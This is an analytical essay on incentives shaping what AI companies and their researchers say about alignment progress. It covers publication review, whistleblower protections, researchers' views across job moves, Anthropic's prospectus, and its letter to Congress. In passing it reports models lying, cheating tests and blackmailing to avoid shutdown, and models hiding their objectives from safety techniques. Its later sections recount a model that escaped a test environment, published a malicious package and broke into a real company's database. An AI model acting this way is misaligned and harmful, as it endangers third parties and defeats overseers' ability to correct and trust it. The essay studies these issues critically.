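Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers working on one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. Its sources said DeepMind had blocked one paper that was unflattering to its own Gemini model, and another, which exposed a weakness in ChatGPT, for fear of seeming hostile to a rival. A person close to DeepMind said it doesn't block papers on security flaws.

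OpenAI has faced a similar complaint. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, and that an economist had quit, feeling that the company's economic research was turning into advocacy. OpenAI responded that it had expanded the scope of this research.

These disputes are hard for outsiders to judge because every research organisation rejects weak papers, and an author whose paper is blocked will rarely think it was weak. None of the disputes concerned a finding that alignment was off track. But they show that publication review can filter out unwelcome results, so a series of encouraging alignment papers from one company is weaker evidence than it would be if the company published everything.

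### What the public hears when some people stay silent

Suppose 100 people leave a company and 40 of them are worried about alignment. Three quarters of the worried people stay silent, and half of the other 60 speak well of the company. The public then hears from 10 worried people and 30 content ones. Someone who took those who spoke as representative would conclude that 25% of the people who left were worried, when the true figure is 40%.

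The size and even the direction of the error depend on how often each group speaks:

| Worried leavers who speak | Content leavers who speak | Voices the public hears | Apparent share worried (true share 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 10 worried, 30 content | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 20 worried, 30 content | 40% |
| 25% | 10% | 10 worried, 6 content | 63% |

Silence doesn't distort the estimate if both groups are equally quiet, as in the second row. The third row may be closer to what happens with public resignations, because contented staff rarely resign publicly. Contracts that restrict criticism shift the result towards the first row.

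A listener who knew how often worried and content former staff each speak up could calculate the true share who are worried, but in practice nobody knows these rates. If 100 people leave, and 10 say they are worried while 30 say they are content, the number who are worried could be anywhere from 10 to 70, because any of the 60 who stay silent could be worried too.

The canaries post proposed a way to narrow that range. Former staff who were free to speak would say so publicly, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. This can show who is free to criticise, but not what the silent ones think. An anonymous survey of former staff, run by someone outside the company, would be a better way to find that out.

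### What whistleblower laws protect

In the private sector, American whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who report illegal activity. No law requires alignment to be on track, so a researcher who thinks it isn't usually has no violation to report. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind criticized this gap in a June 2024 open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

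OpenAI employees asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators. They also wanted protection for people who go public after other channels have failed, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. In response, OpenAI pointed to its question sessions with the board and its leaders' office hours.

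A month later, anonymous OpenAI employees alleged to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements had obstructed even reports of illegality. They said staff had to notify OpenAI of any contact with regulators and waive their right to whistleblower payments (Nicodemus, *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*). OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Whistleblowers*).

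California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff who warn of a specific and substantial danger even when no law has been broken. The danger must be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) points out in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies. The law protects these warnings only when they come from employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher like Jacob Coxon would probably not have qualified.

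EU law protects people who report breaches of EU law, which now include breaches of the AI Act. It protects going to the press only in limited circumstances, which OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists for its European staff. For example, the person may have already reported the problem and seen no proper action, or may reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Someone who fears extinction might claim such a danger, but would still need to connect it to a breach of the law.

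The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people in the United States. It would protect private-sector staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Senators from both parties introduced it and referred it to a committee in May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists no action since. In June 2026 two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that, as of mid-September, no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

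Even this bill might not protect the opinion that alignment is off track. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen that a model could break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face. That warning would concern a particular system and a particular way it could cause harm. "We are not on track to align superintelligence" is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, and a court could easily find it too general. These laws are also mainly designed for reports to managers and authorities, so they would give little help to an employee who replies on X to a chief executive's claims about progress.

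Company policies cover a wider range of concerns. OpenAI's policy treats "gaps in alignment" as a legitimate safety concern and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises one in good faith. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). But when OpenAI reviews such a concern, it checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, not whether they decided correctly. The policy also lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

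Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its scaling policy. Its rules on other misconduct were still private when AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) appeared. An employee who thinks Anthropic is following its scaling policy but that alignment is still off track would have nothing to report under the published policy.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic and Google DeepMind selected the option saying that their whistleblowing policies covered cases where outsiders are misled about AI capabilities or public claims differ from internal practice. OpenAI did not select it.

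A right against retaliation is also hard to enforce. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, and colleagues deciding whether to speak up can't be sure either.

### The case for confidentiality

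Some secrecy makes AI safer, because a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail could help attackers get around them, and leaked training methods would help less careful rivals move faster. Companies also have an ordinary commercial interest in their trade secrets, which the law protects in every industry.

Confidentiality can also make people more candid inside a company. A safety team that expects its risk assessments to reach the newspapers may write them more cautiously, or managers may show them to fewer people. In July 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to share completely unredacted risk reports with all regular-clearance staff with a promise to share them with at least 200 employees. It said some information relevant to the risks was too sensitive to circulate more widely in a growing company. The change may be sensible, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if the public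 version is too optimistic.

The need to protect secrets doesn't justify a non-disparagement clause, since confidentiality agreements already protect them. The usual defence of such clauses is that a company often can't answer a former employee's accusations without revealing private details about other people. This concern is reasonable in a dispute about a dismissal, but much less so in a disagreement about whether alignment is on track.

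In 2018 Paul Christiano suggested a way for staff to correct their employer without leaking anything. A company would underline certain public statements, and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions that the company had to display beside them. Barnes thinks this would suit promises to pause development at a given level of capability. It would also suit claims about alignment progress. If a company underlined "alignment is on track" and no caveats appeared, the silence of its staff would become some evidence that they agreed, provided they trusted the anonymity.

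## The same researchers' views before and after changing employer

Even if every employee could speak freely, optimism among a company's staff might only show that it hires optimists. Following one person from job to job partly avoids this problem, because their temperament and background stay roughly the same while their stake changes. If someone who thought alignment nearly hopeless at a nonprofit became confident soon after joining a frontier developer, the company's hiring of optimists would not easily explain the change.

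The main weakness of this method is that the evidence about AI changes during the same years in which researchers change jobs. Transformer reported that in January 2026 David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If he had left his government agency for Anthropic that month, the new job would have looked like the obvious explanation.

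To isolate a job's effect on researchers' views, a study would need to compare people who moved with similar people who didn't over the same period, ideally people who turned down an offer from the same company. The "before" statements should also date from well before the offer, since people often change jobs because their views have already started to shift. Nobody seems to have done such a study, but several prominent researchers have written enough to allow a rough comparison.

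### Jan Leike at OpenAI and Anthropic

Leike was optimistic about alignment well before he joined Anthropic. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written at OpenAI, he gave five reasons:

- Language models already know a lot about what people value.
- Researchers only have to align a model that is good enough to do alignment research.
- Checking this research should be easier than producing it.
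- Researchers can measure their progress and adjust.
- Language models will become clever enough to help.

Experiments had also pleasantly surprised him. A moderate amount of training on human feedback improved people's ratings of a model's answers as much as making the model over 100 times larger. In another experiment, critiques written by AI helped people find 50% more flaws in a piece of work.

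In July 2023 Leike told Filan there was an 85% chance that some version of OpenAI's plan would succeed in aligning superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier, when he had the same employer. He also told Wiblin that the plan was "pretty likely going to work". A play-money prediction market gave the plan only a 15% chance, but as Leike pointed out, that was for success within four years.

Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, after publicly criticising OpenAI's priorities. In 2025, models that had gone through more reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates. This made Leike nervous enough to write a memo about it for his colleagues. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than he had ever been, though he gave no new probability.

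He mentioned the memo in his public essay only to say that it hadn't aged well, so outsiders heard about his worry after he had stopped worrying. He may have had good reasons to keep it internal, but if staff often keep such worries internal, the public will get a more optimistic picture than colleagues do, even if nobody says anything false.

### What Leike measured, and the objections

Besides the automated auditing scores, Leike's main evidence was how easily Anthropic had fixed one fault. In some test scenarios, earlier models had blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike also judged GPT-5.2 to be as well aligned as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, even though he had left its developer, OpenAI, in protest. This counts against the idea that he was simply promoting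 his employer's products. Boaz Barak of OpenAI described a similar trend in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, but added that models still couldn't reliably withstand deliberate attacks.

One reader asked Leike whether developers were treating the symptoms of misalignment without fixing the cause. He replied that he would be sceptical too if auditing were the only evidence, but that other tests, tools for looking inside models and daily use by millions of people all supported the same conclusion. Redwood Research disagrees about what daily use shows, and observes that AI company employees are especially likely to consider current models well aligned. In the discussion of its post, an employee of one of these companies admitted to sometimes calling current models "pretty aligned".

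The break-ins of summer 2026 are a stronger objection. They came after Leike's essay, and a score near zero on blackmail scenarios hadn't ruled them out.

Other objections concern Leike's plan to hand alignment research over to AI. He concedes that his team made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", meaning difficult work with no clear right answer, which include alignment research. He thinks researchers can get round this by giving models the parts of the work that can be scored, or by having them try many ideas and repeat the most interesting results. A commenter on the essay answered that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Leike agreed that this was a worry, but expected people to go on checking the important results for some time. *Automated alignment is harder than you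 think* (2026), from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines a similar plan, in which researchers first confirm that their AI agents aren't scheming, then use them to build the safety case for each new generation.

Some of Leike's reasons for optimism have also weakened. In 2022 he reassured readers that an automated researcher wouldn't need much agency or the ability to run arbitrary code. By 2026 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and carrying out standard experiments mostly by itself. The safety margin he had described was smaller, yet he was more optimistic. He can fairly reply that he had also learned that developers could correct the faults that came with more reinforcement learning. But someone with a motive to stay optimistic would also find new reasons when the old ones stopped applying.

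Leike's caution has been as consistent as his optimism. In both essays he says that researchers are still working in "easy mode", because models aren't yet smarter than people, and that success now doesn't guarantee success later. His optimism predates any shares in Anthropic, but he has worked for frontier developers throughout (he was at DeepMind before OpenAI), so his record can't show what he would believe without a stake in one.

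### Evan Hubinger from MIRI to Anthropic

Hubinger's change of employer should reveal an incentive effect, if there is one. He spent three years at MIRI, one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field, and joined Anthropic in January 2023. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* (2023), he said the move did not reflect any substantive change in his beliefs about AI safety and described his risk estimates as "on the pessimistic side". He wanted to be closer to the most advanced models.

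About a year later he gave a talk on three ways that training could produce a misaligned model. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he revisited his estimates of the chance that each would be catastrophic:

| Source of misalignment | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character from the many a model has learned to imitate | 10–15% | No new figure |
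| Training on long-term goals in the real world produces a power-seeking agent | 20–25% | No new figure, but still his greatest concern |

If the three risks are independent, the 2024 figures imply a 32–43% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Only the estimate for the first risk fell, and using the lower figure reduces this chance only slightly, to 29–39%. Since around the time he joined Anthropic, Hubinger had also been arguing, in research he began at MIRI, that text prediction was fairly safe.

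He explains that the second risk could grow as models become more capable. A weak model can only imitate a superintelligence poorly, so training favours less ambitious characters, and the misaligned ones reveal their misalignment. A more capable model could play a superintelligence convincingly, and a misaligned character would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

In the third risk, an agent with long-term goals of its own also has a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changes those goals. Training then has nothing to correct, and the goals can stay as they are or drift further from what people want.

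Hubinger supports having AI do alignment research, but he doesn't think people can leave the hard parts to it. People may have to solve some of those parts first to make the AI trustworthy, and in a race the AI might have too little time to finish.

The essay began as an internal document for Anthropic staff, and Hubinger published an adapted version about a month later. This suggests that he said much the same thing in public as in private, at least on this subject.

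Hubinger's view of Anthropic may have shifted more than his view of alignment. In January 2023 he thought the company's strategy seemed reasonable, but he was "quite uncertain". In a later comment, collected on his forum profile, he called Anthropic "very good" and told readers to bear in mind that he worked there. Working among people he likes may have changed his view, or he may have seen things that impressed him.

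Hubinger leads the team that looks for flaws in Anthropic's alignment work, so he also has a professional reason to think the flaws are serious, even if the company would rather they weren't. In *evhub's shortform*, a thread where he invited criticism of Anthropic, one reader doubted that his team would really challenge the beliefs behind the company's strategy. His November essay partly challenges the hopeful beliefs, but still treats work on frontier models as part of the solution.

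### The outsider who was more optimistic

Adrià Garriga-Alonso made the most detailed case for optimism in reply to Hubinger. He had worked at two nonprofits, FAR.AI and Redwood Research, rather than for a frontier developer.

Garriga-Alonso argued that no single new model will suddenly be able to seize power, so developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. He thought each aligned model can help align a slightly smarter successor, which will be less capable than its supervisor for most of its training. He also expected misaligned characters to stay easy to catch, because models learn them from text written by people, who were not superintelligent.

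Hubinger agreed that one model probably couldn't seize power by itself. He was more worried that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research and build a successor loyal to itself, in which case developers might never notice the failure they were supposed to learn from. He also thought the gap between successive models would grow, which would make supervision harder. Another reader objected that whether the gap grows depends on the units, since it looks constant if models are rated by how often one beats another. Hubinger added that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems, which was inside information that counted against the optimistic view.

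So an outsider was more hopeful than an Anthropic employee, the opposite of what you would expect from their employers' interests. Garriga-Alonso had less incentive than most to reach his conclusion, since it implied that his own kind of work was no longer needed. He says in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that he is "not fully convinced" of it. As a mentor in a training programme for AI safety researchers, he calls the alignment of current models basically solved but still wants work on aligning future ones.

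### Paul Christiano's different numbers

Christiano has moved between the groups more than anyone else here. He ran alignment research at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, went to the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

Christiano's estimates are easy to misread as a change of mind because they are for different outcomes. In 2019, while at OpenAI, he told AI Impacts that failures of alignment might reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, but stressed that the number was made up. In March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander listed him at 10–20% in *Why I am not as much of a doomer* (2023). A month later, in *My views on “doom”* (2023), Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

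The 46% includes disasters that have nothing to do with alignment, so the gap between it and the 10% doesn't show that Christiano became far more pessimistic after leaving OpenAI for a nonprofit. He wrote the post partly because people kept confusing the risk of everyone dying with the risk of a bad future. The 10% and 22% are the closest in meaning, but they still measure different things, and he regarded such numbers as rough guesses.

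He doesn't seem to have published any estimates from his time in government. His warning of a permanent loss of control, which Axios reported when he joined OpenAI's board, applies only if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, so it can't be compared with the 22%, which allowed for some effort to prevent a takeover. He wrote the warning as he joined, so it shows what he believed before the position had time to influence him.

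### Joe Carlsmith's doubts before he started

Carlsmith also wrote down his views before starting a new job. After nearly seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, he left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document describing how it should behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help, and that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure of that than he wanted to be.

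He was much less positive about the technology. He gave a double-digit probability that AI of the kind Anthropic builds will destroy humanity's entire future, and he believed that nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he could describe was to get lucky or have AI solve the problem, and working through the details had made him more pessimistic. He thought a wiser world would not yet allow any company to build superintelligence, and that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own.

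Carlsmith expected to be more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee, so any drift towards his colleagues' views should be noticeable. He named several possible causes of such a drift, including that Anthropic might be an echo chamber and that his salary and shares might make him reluctant to harm the business. He planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with him and to keep his finances secure enough that he could leave. But he refused to promise that nothing he learned would bring him closer to his colleagues' views. That is reasonable, but it means that if he becomes more optimistic, no one, including him, will know for certain why.

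One reader of Carlsmith's post asked why he was comfortable taking shares. The reader thought that anyone assessing Claude's character should make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by finding that further training was unsafe. Refusing the shares would have removed one possible influence on Carlsmith, but his salary and colleagues could still have influenced him.

He also negotiated what he could say. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He said that being unable to write as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave.

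### Dario Amodei before and after founding Anthropic

Amodei took AI risk seriously long before he co-founded Anthropic. In October 2013, before he worked in AI, he discussed MIRI's strategy with its leaders. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he saw no reason in principle why an artificial general intelligence couldn't destroy humanity.

He still says similar things. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Transformer quotes him more recently as saying that problems are especially likely once AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will then have many more ways to deceive them. He therefore can't simply have invented his warnings to market Anthropic.

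In November 2026 he wrote that careful developers could make the risk very small. The early remarks don't show whether he already believed this before founding the company. Someone who thinks AI could destroy humanity might believe that good choices would almost certainly prevent it, or that nothing would.

### Who moved towards the employer's view

| Person | Move | Before | After | Closer to the new employer's view of alignment? |
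|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | OpenAI to Anthropic, 2024 | 85% that some version of the plan would work (2023) | Increasingly looks solvable (2026) | He was already close to it |
| Hubinger | MIRI to Anthropic, 2023 | Pessimistic, and uncertain about Anthropic | Hard and unsolved (2025); over 10% chance of extinction within a decade (2026) | No, though he seems to think better of the company |
| Christiano | Research and government to OpenAI's board, 2026 | 22% chance of AI takeover (2023) | Expects permanent loss of control without more robust alignment | No sign of it on arrival |
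| Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, 2025 | Double-digit risk and no adequate plan | His statement dates from before he started | Can't tell |
| Amodei | OpenAI to founding Anthropic, 2021 | AI could in principle destroy humanity (2017) | 25% chance of a very bad outcome (2025); the right choices can make the risks very small (2026) | He sets the company's view |

None of the five clearly became more hopeful about alignment because of a new job. But only Hubinger's case is much of a test, since he moved from outside the frontier developers to inside one and has published his views for years since then. Suppose 30% of people who make this move become more optimistic because of it. One such person picked at random would still show no effect 70% of the time. Ten people all showing no effect would be much better evidence, since that would happen only about 3% of the time.

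These five are also unlikely to be typical. They are well known partly because they have published their opinions at length, so a change of mind would embarrass them more than it would an engineer who has never written about alignment. They can easily find another job if they fall out with an employer. Less prominent staff depend more on their employer's goodwill and may be more easily influenced, but they rarely leave a public record of their views from before they were hired.

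## What one company tells the public, investors and lawmakers

Incentives could also affect how a single company describes alignment to different audiences. The state of alignment is the same whether Anthropic is describing it to shareholders, reporters or Congress, so if the description changes, the audience may be the reason. But the descriptions could also differ because a company of more than 5,000 people has lawyers, researchers and lobbyists who may disagree or not know what the others have said.

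### Which mistakes each audience can punish

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of it is a prospectus for investors, which must list the main risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement contains an important falsehood or is misleading because it leaves out a fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them, and if the shares have fallen, they can recover much of their loss.

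The lawyers who draft a prospectus have good reason to include even risks that the company's leaders consider remote. The company could lose billions in lawsuits if it leaves out a danger that later occurs, but it loses very little by listing one that never does, because nobody can sue over a disaster that didn't happen. Courts are also more forgiving of a wrong forecast if it came with specific warnings.

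Reassurance is legally riskier. If a company told investors that alignment was on track while its own tests suggested otherwise, calling the claim an opinion might not protect the company. In a 2015 case involving the company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company omits facts that undercut it. Vague praise is much safer because courts call it puffery and usually assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. "We put safety first" would probably count as puffery.

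A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence of what the company's leaders believe. As an invented example, suppose lawyers would include a warning about extinction 95% of the time if the leaders took the danger seriously, and 80% of the time if the leaders thought it far-fetched but some employees had raised it in public. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the leaders took the danger seriously should raise that only to 54% after reading the warning.

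Statements about the present are better evidence because they are either true or false on the day of filing. Courts have also let investors sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened.

Customers may leave if a company's product sounds dangerous, and worried staff may leave if the company sounds complacent. Members of Congress can hold hearings and write laws, but a member can't force a company to answer questions without a committee subpoena.

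### The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic tells investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its public purpose. The risk factors are much gloomier. Nolan (2026) quotes several that bear on alignment in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The right-hand column shows what the company's leaders and staff had said elsewhere.

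| Subject | Anthropic to investors | Anthropic's leaders and staff elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that exists "within our organization" | Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, and Hubinger at more than 10% within a decade |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" | Amodei warned in September that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet |
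| Measuring alignment | Its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" | Leike reported large improvements in January, based mainly on automated auditing |
| AI doing safety research | Misaligned models "could undermine that work" | Leike plans to hand much of alignment research to AI |

The extinction warning is probably the least informative of the four. It was already in a draft when The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) appeared on 29 September, three weeks after Hubinger's post. By then, leaving extinction out would have been legally risky, since an investor could have pointed to a senior employee's warning in front of tens of millions of people. The words "within our organization" may be there for the same reason. Two days after the post, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised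 the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would handle the subject.

The passage on measuring alignment deserves more weight because the reason Anthropic gives for it is a current problem. The company told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It had little to gain by making this up. The admission also weakens Leike's case from January, because better auditing scores count for less if the audits are becoming less reliable.

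Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. But those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, ran to 50,400, so a long list doesn't necessarily mean an unusually dangerous product.

Nolan thought these were perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company trying to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most alignment problems as routine. Nolan was comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was judging it by how seriously he thinks the danger should be taken. The phrase "could pose" fits a one-in-a-million chance as well as Amodei's 10–25%.

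Anthropic was more reassuring to the press than to investors. After Coxon resigned in September, it pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A month later, it warned investors in its prospectus that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as quoted in Ortutay's (2026) *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Both statements can be true, since the first is about existing safeguards and the second is about future models.

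The tone changes with the author even within the prospectus. The founders wrote in a letter to prospective shareholders that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Nolan reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, stressed its "safety-first" culture at the Nasdaq ceremony on 19 November and joked that many people had called Anthropic weird. Investors could not easily sue over either the letter's statement or Amodei's remarks.

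### What investors heard about slowing down

In September, Amodei called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors in October that it would bring in outside evaluators on its own, but that the rest of the slowdown would have to apply across the industry. He also reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. These positions are compatible, because a company can compete hard while asking for a rule that would slow everyone, including itself.

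Less than two weeks after the flotation, Amodei announced the pretraining delay and the pause on releases, which went further than investors had reason to expect Anthropic to go alone. Anyone who had bought shares because of the October prospectus might have felt misled, but the share price rose on the news, so few of them probably minded. The timing is also consistent with Anthropic holding back an unwelcome announcement until it had the money, though Amodei had argued for slowing down well before the sale.

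Anthropic did update investors on one point before the flotation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that Anthropic added to its amendment of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress. Eight days later it told investors that it had met the threshold. The risk of a lawsuit seems to have helped prompt this disclosure, since Anthropic could have been sued for selling shares without saying that it expected to reach the threshold.

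### What was at stake in the flotation

Two days before trading began, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which it and some existing holders offered 825 million shares at $70–78 each. That would have raised $58–64 billion, nearly all of it for Anthropic, or up to $74 billion if the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them. The sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so the final price, the number of shares or both must have been higher than planned. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November.

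A statement that lowered Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation by 1% would have cost shareholders $15 billion. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to put its worst news where investors expect pessimistic warnings from lawyers, and the warnings didn't stop them from buying. Some presumably took the passages on extinction as boilerplate. Others may have reasoned that the risk of extinction should hardly affect what they pay for a share, because they wouldn't be alive to bear the loss.

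Anthropic's spending commitments give it a longer-lasting stake. Rijo reports that the company had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all on computing power and related infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $17 billion in revenue and made an operating loss of $567 million. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. A long halt to AI development could leave Anthropic paying for computers it had planned to use for training new models, so it has a large financial interest in concluding that development can safely continue.

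### The letter to Congress

Anthropic's clearest inconsistency concerned the break-ins of summer 2026. It told Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", although its own researchers had judged the behaviour misaligned. Nathan Calvin listed the sentence among criticisms that Mowshowitz reprints, and noted that Anthropic later walked it back.

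The incidents took place during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database.

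| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its test transcripts, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents and describes them as closer to operational failures |
| 10 August | Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress send Anthropic 17 questions |
| 24 August | Anthropic replies |
| 31 August | Anthropic publicly admits a "failure of operational security" and that its models are not "perfectly aligned" |
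| 2 September | Casar calls the reply insufficient and asks for full answers by 15 September |
| Later in September | Anthropic publishes its assessment, which finds misalignment and reports a fourth incident |
| October | Amodei accepts that Anthropic could have handled the letter better |

In July, Anthropic based its conclusion on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked, which repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the members of Congress cited Anthropic's own finding that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the models' supposed belief in any other way.

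The September assessment reports several such tests. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model individual outputs from the incident without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

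Anthropic concluded that its models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

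The sentence in the letter to Congress is partly defensible if you read it narrowly. The assessment found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with one another or tried to evade oversight, so "misaligned behaviour" is accurate but "misaligned goals" may not be. Anthropic also still believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" conflicts with the assessment. The misconfiguration helps explain the break-ins but doesn't excuse the models' behaviour, and Anthropic itself wrote that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of defence fail.

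How serious the inconsistency is depends on when Anthropic wrote the sentence, and Calvin's list doesn't date the letter. If the letter was the August reply, Anthropic wrote it before finishing its investigation, though Casar (2026) quotes an awkward passage from the same reply, which says Mythos 5 recognised that publishing the package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". If the letter was a later reply, Anthropic may have told Congress one thing after publishing the opposite on its website, which would be much harder to excuse.

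Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, said publicly that the wording was a mistake and did not reflect the company's best understanding. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei took responsibility but thought a company should expect to make some errors of this kind. That's reasonable in general, but honest errors should sometimes make a company look worse than it is, and this one made Anthropic look better to people who can regulate it. One letter can't establish a pattern, but the company's other replies to lawmakers would be worth checking for errors in the same direction.

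Anthropic has told lawmakers at least once that AI systems can act in ways their creators didn't intend. Its co-founder Jack Clark (2025) said this in testimony to a House committee, and added that developers must confront the risk. But he was speaking about AI in general, before the break-ins, and admitting a general danger harms a company less than admitting that its own model attacked somebody. Clark also told the committee that Anthropic could reduce the risk of misuse through testing and controls, whereas Chinese models such as DeepSeek's lacked similar protections.

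The September assessment is stronger evidence of candour than Clark's testimony, because Anthropic published it while preparing to sell shares. But the assessment also partly served the company's interests, since Anthropic used the findings to support its call for a slower pace across the industry and reported that its newer models behaved better.

### OpenAI's statements to different audiences

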